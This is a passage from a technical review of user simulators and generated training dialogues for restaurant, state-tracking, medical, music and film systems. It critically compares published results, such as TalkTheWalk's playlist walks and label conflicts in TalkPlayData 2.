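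A developer who went by success with the training simulator would have ranked the workers' favourite fifth of six. The rank correlation between that score and the workers' verdict is only 0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the readers' ratings of the simulators it is −0.09, so the dialogues that read best did not come from the simulators that trained best. Average success across all six simulators does much better, at 0.83. (Six systems are too few for precise correlations, but the contrast is large.)

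The cross-simulator results are the opposite of those from 2018. Systems trained with rule-based callers succeeded in 77% to 98.5% of dialogues with learned callers, while systems trained with learned callers succeeded in only 20% to 35.5% of dialogues with rule-based ones.

Shi and colleagues attributed this to gaps in the learned simulators' coverage. Their rules made the simulated user ask "are there any other options?" after some recommendations. The learned simulators mostly followed the most common paths through the recordings and asked this less often, so the systems trained with them had little practice answering it when real people asked. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of how often each simulator used each act. A more direct test would be to remove that rule from the agenda and train the system again.

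Their explanation for the success of retrieved sentences is weaker. They credit the variety of language, and the rule-based simulator with retrieval did have the largest vocabulary, 383 words compared with 180 with templates. But the rule-based simulator with generated sentences had the smallest, 159 words, and the system trained with it did just as well with people.

Four years later, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran another human trial on the same task in *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* Success was 84% for rules with retrieval, 76% for rules with templates and 34% for learned acts with templates. This supports the ranking, but it isn't independent evidence. The systems were apparently the same ones trained in 2019, because their scores with Shi and colleagues' simulators are identical to the 2019 figures, so any luck in the original training would have carried over. Success rates also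 evidently depend heavily on the panel. Workers in 2019 had reported that the system for learned acts with templates solved the problem 78.1% of the time, and Liu and colleagues had only five people, who each held ten dialogues with every system. Systems that Liu and colleagues trained with several simulators at once reached 90% to 92%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Corpus size is an unlikely explanation, since 1,609 and 1,310 dialogues are close. The rewards were also nearly equivalent. In 2018, a success scored 20 points more than a failure, which equalled the penalty for 20 turns. In 2019, a success added 1 point, a failure subtracted 1 and each turn subtracted 0.1, so the difference between success and failure again equalled the penalty for 20 turns.

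The content of the recordings probably mattered more. The callers recorded for Kreyssig and colleagues' simulator were talking to a machine that misheard them and often had no matching restaurant to offer, so the simulator could learn how people correct a system. The MultiWOZ users, by contrast, were typing to a competent person.

Learned simulators also differ greatly in design. Kreyssig and colleagues' network received a hand-built record of the system's mistakes and unanswered requests, and a separate rule changed its goal. Shi and colleagues' networks had to learn much more of this from text. Sampling may also have helped, because a simulator that always chooses the most likely act almost never does anything unusual.

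The human evidence is also stronger for some comparisons than for others. In 2019, systems trained with rule-based simulators beat those trained with learned ones by eight points when the simulators used retrieved sentences, but by only three when they used templates, which is within the margin of error. Each simulator was also used to train only one system, and the 2018 results show how much the random starting point can matter. The end-to-end simulator's result was far too poor to be explained by the number of raters.

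The studies suggest that the best simulators for training combined hand-built goal tracking with behaviour or wording from real people. Examples are Schatzmann and Young's learned stack, the Neural User Simulator, and Shi and colleagues' rules with retrieved sentences. Learned simulators can imitate users better than agenda-based ones do, as *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found on MultiWOZ, but the readers' ratings in 2019 show that the quality of the imitation may indicate little about a simulator's value for training.

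Language models have since replaced these small networks, but some simulators again separate planning from writing. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have a language model push and pop items on an explicit agenda before it writes the user's next message. With the largest model they tried, this raised an LLM judge's score for faithful behaviour on simulated shop-service tasks from 73.1% to 91.3%. The old trade-off between staying on task and sounding natural also persists. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) find that prompted simulators keep to their goal but sound artificial, while most of those fine-tuned on chatbot logs sound more natural but lose track of the goal.

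## Service dialogues generated together with their labels

A restaurant system has to work out what a user wants before it can choose a reply. Researchers call this step dialogue state tracking. After each user turn, a tracker reads the conversation so far and records what the user wants as slots with values. For example, it should produce restaurant-area = north from "Do you know of any good eateries in the north of Cambridge?" If the user then asks for somewhere moderately priced, it should add the price range and keep the area.

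A tracker doesn't choose replies, so it doesn't need live practice. It learns by supervised fine-tuning on transcripts in which every user turn is labeled with the correct list at that point. The usual score, joint goal accuracy, is the percentage of turns on which the whole list is right. This is a strict measure, because a tracker that gets each of five slots right 95% of the time, independently, gets the whole list right only 77% of the time.

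Normally people have to hold the conversations and then label every turn. According to *SynthDST* (Kulkarni, Tseng and colleagues, 2024), MultiWOZ, the collection that Shi and colleagues used, cost about 30,000 dollars and required 1,249 workers. These figures exclude later work, much of which went into correcting the labels. Version 2.4 has the most thoroughly corrected test labels, and trackers usually score over ten points higher on it than on version 2.2, even though the conversations are the same.

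### Starting from the labels

A generator can avoid the labelling step by choosing the labels first and writing the dialogue to fit them. Niu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Dialogue State Tracking Models through LLM-backed User-Agents Simulation*, did this with GPT-4, which played both the user and the agent. (Builders of music recommenders can do something similar with playlists.)

GPT-4 first writes a profile of what the user wants, such as a moderately priced restaurant in the north for eight people on Monday at 18:00. The program picks one item from the profile, here area = north, and tells GPT-4 to ask a local guide about it without mentioning anything that isn't in the profile. GPT-4 then writes a question about restaurants in the north, and the item the program picked serves as its label. A separate GPT-4 prompt extracts the values from the question, and if they differ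 from the intended ones, GPT-4 writes the question again.

The simulated agent still lacks a price range, so it asks, "Are you looking for something more upscale or casual?" The user wants a place "that's not too expensive", and the price label becomes "moderate". The agent finds several restaurants, recommends Golden Wok, gives the address when asked and makes the booking.

These labels can still be wrong. "Not too expensive" could mean cheap as well as moderate. In another conversation from Niu and colleagues, the profile calls for a guesthouse for six people. When the agent asks how many are coming, the simulated user requests "a single room for the night of this coming Tuesday". The agent books it, and the next prompt tells the simulated user that all its preferences are met. If the label follows the profile, a tracker trained on this dialogue learns to label a request for a single room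 as a booking for six people.

### Generated and real dialogues in two stages

Niu and colleagues gave the user and the system six possible intentions each and fixed most of the transitions between them. For example, if no restaurant fits, the user must change a requirement, and if several fit, the user asks for a recommendation. They also wrote ten templates for rephrasing replies, which GPT-4 expanded into hundreds. They generated 7,556 dialogues, compared with 8,438 real ones in MultiWOZ's training set. Dialogues in the two sets have almost the same number of turns, but the generated turns are about 30% longer.

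The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, first on the generated dialogues and then on the real ones. They reasoned that mixing the two might pull the model away from how real users write. With this order, the model learns the general pattern of a service conversation first and real users' language last.

| Real dialogues used | Version 2.2, real only | Version 2.2, generated and real | Version 2.4, real only | Version 2.4, generated and real |
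|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.8% | 63.1% | 64.6% | 69.7% |
| 2,000 | 62.7% | 64.4% | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| 4,000 | 64.0% | 65.8% | 75.8% | 77.3% |
| All 8,438 | 65.4% | 66.3% | 77.2% | 78.2% |

Adding the generated dialogues to the full real set raises the score by a point or less, which could be partly luck on 1,000 test dialogues. But all eight comparisons favour adding them, and the gain is largest where real data is scarcest. Niu and colleagues conclude that adding generated data to 1,000 real dialogues is about as good as doubling the real ones. That holds on version 2.2, but on version 2.4 adding generated data scores 2.5 points lower than doubling. With 4,000 real dialogues, adding the generated ones slightly beats the full real set on both versions, so the generated data made up for more than 4,000 real conversations.

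The best evidence on training with generated data alone comes from *Diverse and Effective Synthetic Data Generation for Adaptable Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking* (Finch and Choi, 2024), where generated dialogues were a poor replacement for real ones but useful to train on first. Finch and Choi had GPT models invent 1,003 kinds of service conversation, from land surveys to holidays, write five dialogues for each and label them afterwards. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained only on these dialogues scored 23.6% on MultiWOZ 2.4. Further training on real dialogues raised the score to 65.9%, compared with 59.2% for real dialogues alone. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because Finch and Choi tested each MultiWOZ domain, such as hotels, with a model that had seen real dialogues only from the other four.

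Niu and colleagues replaced passages in the real training dialogues with generated ones, one domain at a time. They replaced every hotel passage and retrained the tracker, then did the same for attractions, restaurants, taxis and trains. Accuracy on version 2.2 fell by an average of 0.75 points, with the smallest drop for taxis (0.2) and the largest for trains (1.2).

The loss looks very small partly because the score covers all test turns, including those unrelated to the replaced domain. The replacements affected 31% of the training data on average. If the test conversations have a similar mix, the loss is closer to 2.4 points on the turns that involve the replaced domain. The experiment also needs a third model, trained without any hotel passages, to show how much the generated ones contributed, because a tracker can learn a good deal about dates, areas and prices from the other four domains.

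### What structure adds to the generator

Kulkarni and colleagues controlled generation more tightly than Niu and colleagues. Their program, SynthDST, first draws a conversation state and a plausible pair of consecutive moves, such as an offer followed by a request for more information. It then fills in a template to produce a sentence such as "The restaurant area should be north", which GPT-3.5 rewrites in more natural English. Twenty-two types of move, with two to four templates each, cover every domain. The output is a summary of the conversation so far plus one system turn and one user turn, rather than a full dialogue.

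They chose to have GPT-3.5 rewrite each turn separately after less restrictive methods produced wrong labels. When the model rewrote the user's and system's turns together, it invented values, moved information from one speaker to the other and sometimes dropped a turn. When it rewrote the system's turn first and was then shown the result while rewriting the user's, it still mixed up the two speakers' information. Rewriting the turns separately largely solved the problem, but the turns can't refer to one another very naturally.

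SynthDST's dialogues served as examples in a prompt, not as training data. For each test turn, the program found similar generated snippets and showed them to GPT-3.5, which did the tracking. Accuracy on MultiWOZ 2.1 was 39.9% without examples, 45.4% with generated ones and 46.0% with real ones. Kulkarni and colleagues report this as recovering nearly 98% of the performance with real data, but the model reached 87% of it with no examples. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between no examples and real ones the generated examples closed, which was about 90% on version 2.1 and only 55% on the cleaner version 2.4. Generating a set the size of MultiWOZ cost only about 40 dollars. About 550 snippets with a planned mix of situations did at least as well as 25,000 that covered every combination equally.

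*Simulating Task-Oriented Dialogues with State Transition Graphs and Large Language Models* (Samarinas, Promthaw and colleagues, 2024) describes SynTOD, a generator that uses a graph to structure the whole conversation. The graph's nodes are system states, and its links are possible user actions. For a cooking assistant, one route might go from a search to a recipe, then to its first step, a question about an ingredient, and the next step. SynTOD takes random walks through the graph, and a language model writes each turn from a prompt made for that point on the route. The recipes and products are real, which limits what the model can invent.

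Without the graph, each conversation came from a single prompt. Some user intentions then almost never occurred, and the wording was more repetitive. Samarinas and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 2,000 conversations of each kind. The model trained on conversations generated with the graph identified the user's intention correctly 95.8% of the time for cooking and 83.0% for shopping, compared with 76.2% and 67.2% without the graph. For shopping, the graph also raised the score for slot values from 0.28 to 0.57, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

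These differences probably overstate the benefit. Three other language models wrote the conversations for this cross-simulator test, but they followed the same graph, so the system trained with the graph had the same distribution of intentions in training and testing. SynthDST was at least tested on conversations between people.

### Results since 2024

In 2026, *STREAM* reported a harder test, in which generated dialogues replaced half of the real ones in a training set kept at 2,000 Chinese dialogues. The accuracy of the model Qwen3-8B rose from 93.9% to 96.7% on conversations about cars and from 90.4% to 90.8% on restaurants, but fell from 97.7% to 96.0% on hotels. These percentages fit test sets of 396, 251 and 301 turns. If those are the sizes, the model got eleven more turns right on cars and one more on restaurants, but five fewer on hotels. This is good evidence that replacing half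 the data did little harm, but weak evidence that it helped. Using dialogues generated only from existing ones, without the material mined from live streams, still raised accuracy on cars to 95.7%, which is much of the full gain.

Scores on MultiWOZ itself have changed slowly. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, reached 65.2% on version 2.2 by combining several specialised models, about a percentage point below what Niu and colleagues had achieved two years earlier. Label errors in that version probably lower all the scores.

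The practice of setting the facts before writing the conversation has spread to agents that use tools. In *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026) keep one authoritative record of the simulated world, and every simulated tool's results must come from it. An agent's training conversations therefore can't contain a tool result that contradicts the record.

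### A stronger teacher or a useful simulation?

Simulating users may explain little of the gains that Niu and colleagues found. GPT-4 is a much stronger model than LLaMA 2, and its sentences reflect some of its knowledge of English, including that "upscale" refers to price. LLaMA 2 might have learned as much from real dialogues that GPT-4 had only reworded.

SynthDST offers a partial check, because GPT-3.5 did both the rewriting and the tracking, so there was no stronger teacher. With the smallest set, the gain on MultiWOZ 2.1 was roughly six points. Nearly four of those came from the templates alone, before any language model had rewritten them, and natural wording added about two. A gain evidently does not require a strong writer, at least when the dialogues serve as examples in a prompt. But such examples may mostly teach a model the labelling conventions. For instance, MultiWOZ's annotators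 treated parking = yes and parking = free as the same thing, which a model could not work out from general knowledge.

The results of Zhu and colleagues also support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 and far stronger than LLaMA 2, tracked only 38.4% of turns correctly on version 2.2, even with examples in its prompt. Newer models may do better, but a model can clearly be strong in general without knowing this task. In SynTOD's comparison, the same teacher, GPT-4, appears to have written the conversations both with and without the graph. If so, the large difference between the two must come from the structure or from its match with the test.

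None of this shows that the simulated users have to be realistic. Finch and Choi removed every generated domain that resembled the ones in MultiWOZ, including hotels, restaurants and general travel planning, and trained the model again. The score was 66.3%, no worse than before, so practice with lifelike hotel guests can't explain the gain. Variety is a better explanation, because a model that has matched thousands of slot descriptions to text can cope with a new one. When Finch and Choi removed the similar domains from an older collection, which covered only 16 domains and whose sentences crowdworkers had reworded, the score fell from 65.1% to 61.8%.

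Correct labels and wide coverage seem to explain most of the improvement in these studies. The teacher's knowledge probably helped too, but nobody has measured how much it contributed to the LLaMA 2 result. Measuring that would require training LLaMA 2 on dialogues it wrote itself from the same profiles.

### Wrong labels and uniform conversations

Three people checked a sample of Finch and Choi's dialogues and judged 82% of the labels correct. The researchers blame the wrong labels for the score of 23.6% with generated data alone, but differences between the invented labelling scheme and MultiWOZ's must also have contributed. Training on real dialogues at the end made up for most of these problems, but not always. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model gained 8.6 points from the generated data when Finch and Choi adjusted only a small set of added weights, but lost 1.4 when they retrained the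 whole model. They suspect that full retraining on faulty labels overwrote what the model had already learned.

In Niu and colleagues' replacement experiment, the tracker became no more likely to list a wrong value, but it missed slightly more of the values that users mentioned, as one would expect if the generated users expressed their wishes in too few ways. The loss was only 0.3 points, and four-fifths of the domains were still real.

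*Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (Li, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) measured the quality gap directly in medical conversations. The researchers extracted patient profiles from 256 recorded consultations with patients suspected of having coronary heart disease, then varied the profiles. They had one language model play both the patient and a doctor who followed clinical guidelines, which produced 9,714 dialogues.

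Three medical experts rated 50 real and 50 generated dialogues on a ten-point scale. The real ones averaged between 9.7 and 10 on the four criteria, and the generated ones between 7.5 and 8.5. An LLM judge scored the two sets almost the same, with gaps below 0.4. Human ratings of the generated dialogues had been above 9 when they were compared only with other generated ones, so raters may also need real examples for comparison to notice what is missing. Human and LLM ratings also diverged in SynTOD's evaluation. With the graph, human raters judged 94% of the shopping assistant's replies to be as good as the reference, compared with 68% without it, while the LLM judge Mixtral's figures were 98% and 95%.

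Li and colleagues then fine-tuned three models to act as the doctor, using a mixture in which 97% of the dialogues were generated. The share of key medical information that the model collected rose from 16% to 47% for an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 29% to 45% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It fell from 36% to 23% for a smaller DeepSeek model, whose rate of repeated questions more than doubled. Flawed dialogues can still be useful for training, but the benefit depends on the model. It is also unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to patients, because the test set came from the same mixture and the model that graded the fine-tuned models' overall quality had also helped to filter the generated dialogues.

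Uniform length is one fault that may have passed into a trained system. *CounselTraj* (2026) raises the same concern about psychological counselling, where synthetic sessions are much shorter than role-play with human counsellors, and warns that models may learn hurried progress and rigid replies from them. The generated medical dialogues were instead too long, and their length varied less. They averaged 42 turns with a standard deviation of 4.5, while real consultations averaged 34 with a standard deviation of 12. After fine-tuning, the LLaMA doctor ended 51% of its consultations by itself, which it had never done before. But its consultations still averaged 21.98 exchanges, against an apparent limit of 22, which is about as long as the generated dialogues. The model may have learned to stop at the usual length rather than when it has asked enough questions.

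## Playlist conversations built from curated music collections

Niu and colleagues chose a user's wishes first and had GPT-4 write the dialogue around them, so they didn't have to label the dialogue afterward. A music recommender needs a different kind of label. When someone asks for songs for a long drive, a good answer is a set chosen from several hundred thousand songs that go well together. A language model may invent songs, and few crowdworkers know drum and bass or Japanese pop well enough to choose. But music experts have already published such sets as playlists, usually with a title and a short description.

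In *Conversational Music Retrieval with Synthetic Data* (2022), Leszczynski, Ganti and colleagues proposed turning playlists into conversations, and made 10,000 conversations from 19,156 playlists. The full system, TalkTheWalk, followed in 2023 and generated over one million conversations for about $700.

### A walk from one taste to another

TalkTheWalk represents every song and playlist as a vector, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. In the 2022 version, a neural network learned these positions from the playlists. The network took a playlist's title and five of its songs as input, and training moved the resulting vector towards the vector of another song from the same playlist. Songs that experts often put together therefore end up near one another.

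The generator draws a target playlist, which stands for the taste the user wants to satisfy by the end, and a starting playlist from the same region of the map. At each turn it draws one more playlist and updates the position:

$$r(t+1) = \alpha\, r(t) + \beta\, z(t).$$

Here $r(t)$ is the taste reached so far and $z(t)$ is the playlist just drawn. The 2022 version chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to bring the new position as close as possible to the target $r^{*}$. If $r(t)$, $z(t)$ and $r^{*}$ all have length one, the solution is

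$$\alpha = \frac{a - bc}{1 - c^2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{b - ac}{1 - c^2},$$

where $a$ is the similarity of the current taste to the target, $b$ that of the drawn playlist to the target, and $c$ that of the current taste to the drawn playlist. Suppose $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$. Then $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, so the conversation moves most of the way to the new playlist. If instead $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.6$, then $\beta$ is about −0.28, and the simulated user asks for less of that kind of music.

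The walk is biased because the generator draws each playlist from a shrinking set of those nearest the target. In 2022 it chose from the nearest 128 playlists, then the nearest 64, 32 and 16, and finally took the nearest one. At each turn, the system recommended the 20 songs closest to the new position.

A program then fills in the system's turns from templates, such as "let me also add some songs described as" followed by the playlist's description. A language model writes text only in the next step, when a dialog inpainter, a model trained to restore missing turns in a conversation, supplies what the user might have said in between.

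One of the 2022 conversations starts from a playlist called "80s Sing-Alongs". The inpainter generates a user turn announcing a party with "a disco or 80s feel", and the recommended songs include "Take On Me" and "Karma Chameleon". The next playlist is "Power-up Drum & Bass", so the user asks for drum and bass "to get the party going" and receives tracks by Chase & Status and Pendulum. The third is "Cocktails with Adele". The user asks for a pop song or two to "break up the monotony of DNB", and the system offers "Hello", "Take Me to Church" and "Fix You".

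Because the songs come first, the language model has to write a request that explains them. This usually keeps the request and the answer consistent, but the match is doubtful in the third turn. The songs there are mostly slow, and a host who is tired of drum and bass may still want people to dance. A system trained on this conversation learns that those songs were the right answer.

The inpainter also sometimes copied a description word for word instead of phrasing it as a listener would. Leszczynski and colleagues removed conversations with long copied passages from their test data, about 14% of the total, but mention no such filter for the training data. Because that early test used only generated conversations, it could not have shown whether the copying did harm, and the 23% relative improvement they reported was weak evidence of a benefit for real listeners.

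### Comparison with conversations between people

The TalkTheWalk researchers had human conversations for comparison. For *Beyond Single Items*, Chaganty, Leszczynski and colleagues (2023) had recruited 110 people to build playlists for occasions in their own lives, such as walking to work. Ten people with musical expertise played the role of the system. They searched for songs and added them to a shared playlist, while the user listened, marked songs as liked or disliked, and said what to change. The study produced 917 conversations.

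Human raters judged 50.8% of TalkTheWalk's conversations "very natural", compared with 64.4% of conversations between people. Shi and colleagues' restaurant experiment gives a reason not to put much weight on such ratings, because the simulators whose dialogues read best did not train the best systems.

### Finding songs for real listeners

The system trained on these conversations only chooses songs. It turns the conversation so far, $q$, into a vector $f(q)$ and each song $x$ into a vector $g(x)$, then ranks the songs by the similarity $f(q)^{\top} g(x)$. Leaving out a scaling constant, training on conversation $q_i$ with a suitable song $x_i$ reduces

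$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(f(q_i)^{\top} g(x_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(f(q_i)^{\top} g(x_j)\right)},$$

where the sum covers $x_i$ and songs drawn from other conversations. The suitable song moves closer to the conversation and the others move away. Since the system writes no replies, it can't pick up the language model's stock phrases. Unnatural wording can only hurt it by leaving it unprepared for the way people actually write.

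The researchers tested on 467 of the human conversations and used the other 450 as real training data. Hits@10 is the percentage of turns on which at least one of the system's first ten songs is among those the user wanted in the playlist. Hits@100 is the same measure for the first 100 songs, and the catalogue contains 106,736 songs.

| Training conversations | Hits@10 | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 29.9 | 60.7 |
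| Real only | 32.6 | 58.0 |
| Both | 30.6 | 62.1 |

Training on synthetic conversations alone scored 2.7 points higher on Hits@100 than training on real ones, but 2.7 points lower on Hits@10. With 467 test conversations, either difference could be mostly luck. The clearest benefit came from adding synthetic conversations to the real ones, which raised Hits@100 by 4.1 points but lowered Hits@10 by 2 points.

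Which score matters more depends on the product. If a system shows its ranking directly, Hits@10 is closer to what listeners experience, because they look at only a handful of suggestions. The 450 real conversations were the best training data on that score. If a second model reorders the candidates before listeners see them, it matters more that a good song is somewhere in the first hundred.

The real training data had an advantage in this test. The training and test conversations came from the same ten experts using the same search tool, and users in the test half also liked about 26% of the songs that users liked in the training half. Chaganty and colleagues found that offering everybody the same 100 popular songs from the training half scored 37.9 on Hits@100. A new service whose listeners have different tastes would benefit less from this overlap, so the comparison may understate how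 much synthetic data would help it.

Another possible explanation, less favourable to TalkTheWalk, is that its synthetic conversations included too few requests about artists, the most common kind. In a sample that Chaganty and colleagues labelled by hand, 46% of the preferences users expressed concerned artists. A request such as "More Cardi B" leaves little doubt about which songs should come first, but playlist descriptions probably name artists less often than users do.

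A model's earlier training can matter more than either source of conversations. When Chaganty and colleagues trained two models on the 450 real conversations, Hits@100 was 30.1 for an ordinary language model and 49.6 for one already trained to retrieve text.

In a live test with 11 people, the system trained on synthetic data scored 69.8%, compared with 62.0% for keyword search, which looks for the user's words in song titles, artists and albums. The participants reacted to songs the system itself had chosen, which isn't possible with recorded conversations, so the result supports a real benefit, though the panel was small. The comparison with keyword search also doesn't show whether a system trained on real conversations would have done even better.

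### Why the playlists helped

The hardest part of creating these conversations is choosing songs that belong together, and people had already done that when they made the playlists. The language model wrote only the user's words, so it didn't have to select songs that suit a party and couldn't add one that doesn't exist.

The groups alone were not enough. Chaganty and colleagues also trained a model on 15,276 expert playlists without turning them into conversations, using each description as a request. It scored 43.2 on Hits@100, below the 45.5 of keyword search. The order of the playlists also mattered. In a TalkTheWalk experiment, removing the step that builds a coherent sequence cut the full method's Hits@100 score from 52.4 to 28.9.

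The 2022 paper included a similar comparison in which each turn used an unrelated playlist, so meditation music might follow heavy metal. A system trained on such conversations would learn that earlier turns don't help predict the next songs, and would presumably start to ignore them. But Chaganty and colleagues observed that real users often name the occasion or genre at the beginning and then refine the list without repeating it, so they depend on the system to remember what they said. Using unrelated playlists in the simulated conversations measurably harmed the trained system.

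A different collection, *Reddit2Deezer* (Kim and McAuley, 2026), helps show how much it mattered that a machine wrote the words. Kim and McAuley gathered about 190,000 exchanges from Reddit in which one person asked for music and another recommended some, then had a language model reword them as private chats, keeping the artists and titles. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-2B, on each version and tested it on unseen original Reddit requests.

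The model trained on the original wording had a right answer among its first 20 suggestions 17.7% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the model trained on the machine-reworded version and 2.4% for the model without fine-tuning. Training on the machine wording therefore preserved about three-quarters of the gain. The wording may account for only part of the difference between the two fine-tuned models, because the rewriting also removed Reddit's headings and dropped a few recommendations. Nearly all the exchanges were a single request and answer, so the results provide little evidence about feedback over several turns.

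### Listeners who never change their minds

TalkTheWalk's simulated listener has a fixed target from the first turn. The formula always allows the listener to stay put, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so the best step never leads away from the target. In the 2022 version, the listener always reaches the target on the last of six turns.

Real listeners are less orderly than simulated ones. In one of the conversations that Chaganty and colleagues collected, someone building a workout playlist rejects "Young Forever" as too slow and gets some faster songs, then decides that "So Ambitious", from the earlier batch, is too slow as well. A simulated listener can ask for less of some kind of music, but never to correct a misunderstanding. Each recommendation in a simulated transcript is by construction the answer to the request before it, so the trained system gets no training in recovering from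 mistakes or dropping preferences the listener has abandoned.

The offline test could hardly have revealed how much harm this does. Each participant was asked to build a playlist for one purpose, so they had little reason to change direction. Only about 5% of their preferences were negative. If those requests are about as easy as the rest, a system that failed all of them would lose roughly three points of Hits@100. Each system also continued from a recorded history, so none had to recover from its own bad suggestions.

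The live test could have shown such failures, but the comparison with keyword search was not designed to isolate them. In Chaganty and colleagues' setup, keyword search also matches words from everything the user has said, so both systems might keep suggesting music the user no longer wants. A better test would ask some participants to change their request halfway through and compare a system trained on synthetic conversations with one trained on real ones.

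### When the collection overrides the request

Later generators also choose real items before writing the words. *Music Discovery Dialogue Generation Using Human Intent Analysis and Large Language Model* (2024) describes more than 288,000 conversations made by filtering a song database step by step, and *Automatic Construction of Persian E-Commerce Dialogue Datasets for Conversational Product Search* (2026) applies a similar design to shopping. Conversations made this way can only feature items in the collection. The 2024 paper's song database ends in 2010, as Kim and McAuley point out, so its conversations include no newer songs.

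A collection can also make the answers wrong. TalkPlayData 2, a 2025 set of generated music conversations, has one language model play the listener and another the recommender. The recommender must choose from 16 to 32 songs that a real person played in one session, and it may not repeat any. If the listener asks for a song outside that pool, the recommender has to play something else, and that substitute becomes the correct answer for training and testing. In one conversation, the listener asks for "Mothership Connection (Star Child)" by Parliament, and the answer marked correct is "Intimate Connection" by Kleeer. TalkTheWalk mostly avoids this problem because it picks the songs before it writes the request.

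In *When the Label Ignores the Request*, Suresh (2026) found 82 turns in the development data where the listener asked for a particular song. In 41 of them, the official answer was a different song. These conflicts affected about a sixth of such requests on the first turn and more than two-thirds from the fifth turn on, which is consistent with the pool running out of songs.

Suresh then measured whether this fault passed into a trained recommender. Two ranking models received the same conversations and the same signal indicating when a listener had named a song. One learned only from the official answers. For the other, Suresh added the requested song as another correct answer in 1,873 of the 121,592 training turns (1.5%) and gave those turns less weight. The first model learned to disregard what listeners asked for. On the 41 conflicting turns, it left the requested song out of its top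 20 in 18 cases, while the second did so in only one.

These tests also used generated conversations, so they don't show how often the fault would annoy real listeners. Suresh cites research in which most music searches phrased in ordinary language are for a specific item, but requests for a named song make up only 1% of turns in the benchmark. The benchmark's official score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.1908 to 0.1914 after the repair.

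## Film recommenders trained on generated conversations

TalkTheWalk started from playlists. Film services have plenty of reviews, catalogue descriptions, and records of what each customer bought or rated. In *An Empirical Study on Zero-Data Bootstrapping for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Surana, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a film recommender from this material alone, with no recorded conversations between viewers and recommenders.

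### From reviews to requests

Their program starts with one title from Amazon's film and television reviews. It draws three of its reviews at random, adds a few real requests from Reddit as examples of style, and asks GPT-4o to turn the reviews into a new request. GPT-4o then sees only this request and names 20 films. The request and the 20 titles make one training example, and a smaller model learns to produce the list by supervised fine-tuning. (Because of the Reddit requests, the method isn't entirely free of conversational data, although they supply only the tone.)

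In one example, the reviews were evidently of a Hercules film starring The Rock. The simulated viewer says they watched it and asks for other films that put a new spin on a familiar story. The list of recommendations starts with *Shrek*, *Enchanted* and *Into the Woods*, which suit the request, but it also includes *The Many Adventures of Winnie the Pooh*, which fits less well. Two graduate students rated 100 of these examples on four criteria, and relevance had the lowest average score, 3.79 out of 5.

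In another request, the simulated user asks for a whimsical film with a great cast, then praises *The Brothers Bloom* and adds, "this might be the one!" This simulator artefact probably comes from the reviews, since reviewers write like that but people asking for advice rarely do.

These examples are single requests with answers, not full dialogues. The simulated viewer never replies to a question or turns down a suggestion, so a system trained on these examples gets no practice in handling replies or rejections.

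### Choosing which films to write about

GPT-4o doesn't see the catalogue descriptions or customer records when it writes a request. The program uses them earlier, to choose the films, and the choice matters because every example takes two calls to GPT-4o. The model that will later be trained first turns each film's reviews into a vector $x$, and the program can add the description, the genres or features from customers' histories to what the model reads. One selection method, based on Fisher information, then picks the film with the highest value of

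$$\log\left(1 + x_i^{\top}\Lambda_t\, x_i\right), \qquad \Lambda_t = \Big(I + \sum_{j \in R_t} x_j x_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1},$$

where $R_t$ is the set of films it has picked so far.

If every vector has length one, the first film scores $\log 2$, about 0.69. An exact duplicate then scores only $\log 1.5$, about 0.41, while a film whose vector is at right angles to the first still scores 0.69. The method therefore tends to pick films unlike those already chosen. A second method, Jensen–Shannon diversity, sorts the films into clusters and gives priority to those that lie between clusters or differ from the average of the earlier picks.

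Surana and colleagues tested the trained systems on two collections of human conversations about films. ReDial has 10,006 conversations in which one paid worker asked for films and another recommended them, and INSPIRED has 1,001 conversations. They scored the selection methods by NDCG@10, which gives more credit the higher the right film appears among the first ten. With the same number of calls to GPT-4o, the smallest model scored 8.2% on ReDial with Fisher selection and 8.1% with Jensen–Shannon selection, compared with 6.5% with random selection and 6.8% with selection of the most-reviewed films. Fisher and Jensen–Shannon selection also led on INSPIRED, by about half a percentage point. Adding descriptions or customer records raised scores further, mainly when more calls to GPT-4o were allowed.

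### How much the reviews added

The main baseline was a naive method in which GPT-4o generated training examples without reviews. The table gives Recall@10, the percentage of test cases in which the system's first ten suggestions include the film the human recommender suggested.

| Model and test | No fine-tuning | Naive examples | Examples from reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ReDial | 8.2 | 9.3 | 11.4 |
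| Qwen2.5-1.5B, INSPIRED | 2.0 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ReDial | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, INSPIRED | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ReDial | 22.7 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, INSPIRED | 12.0 | 12.9 | 13.1 |

The examples from reviews scored highest in every row, but only the smallest model benefited much from the reviews. For Qwen3-4B on ReDial, the naive examples supplied about four-fifths of the gain, and the remaining 0.7 points are little more than the standard error of either score. Surana and colleagues call grounding in reviews the decisive factor. That fits the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but Qwen3-4B seems to have gained mostly from learning which films GPT-4o tends to recommend.

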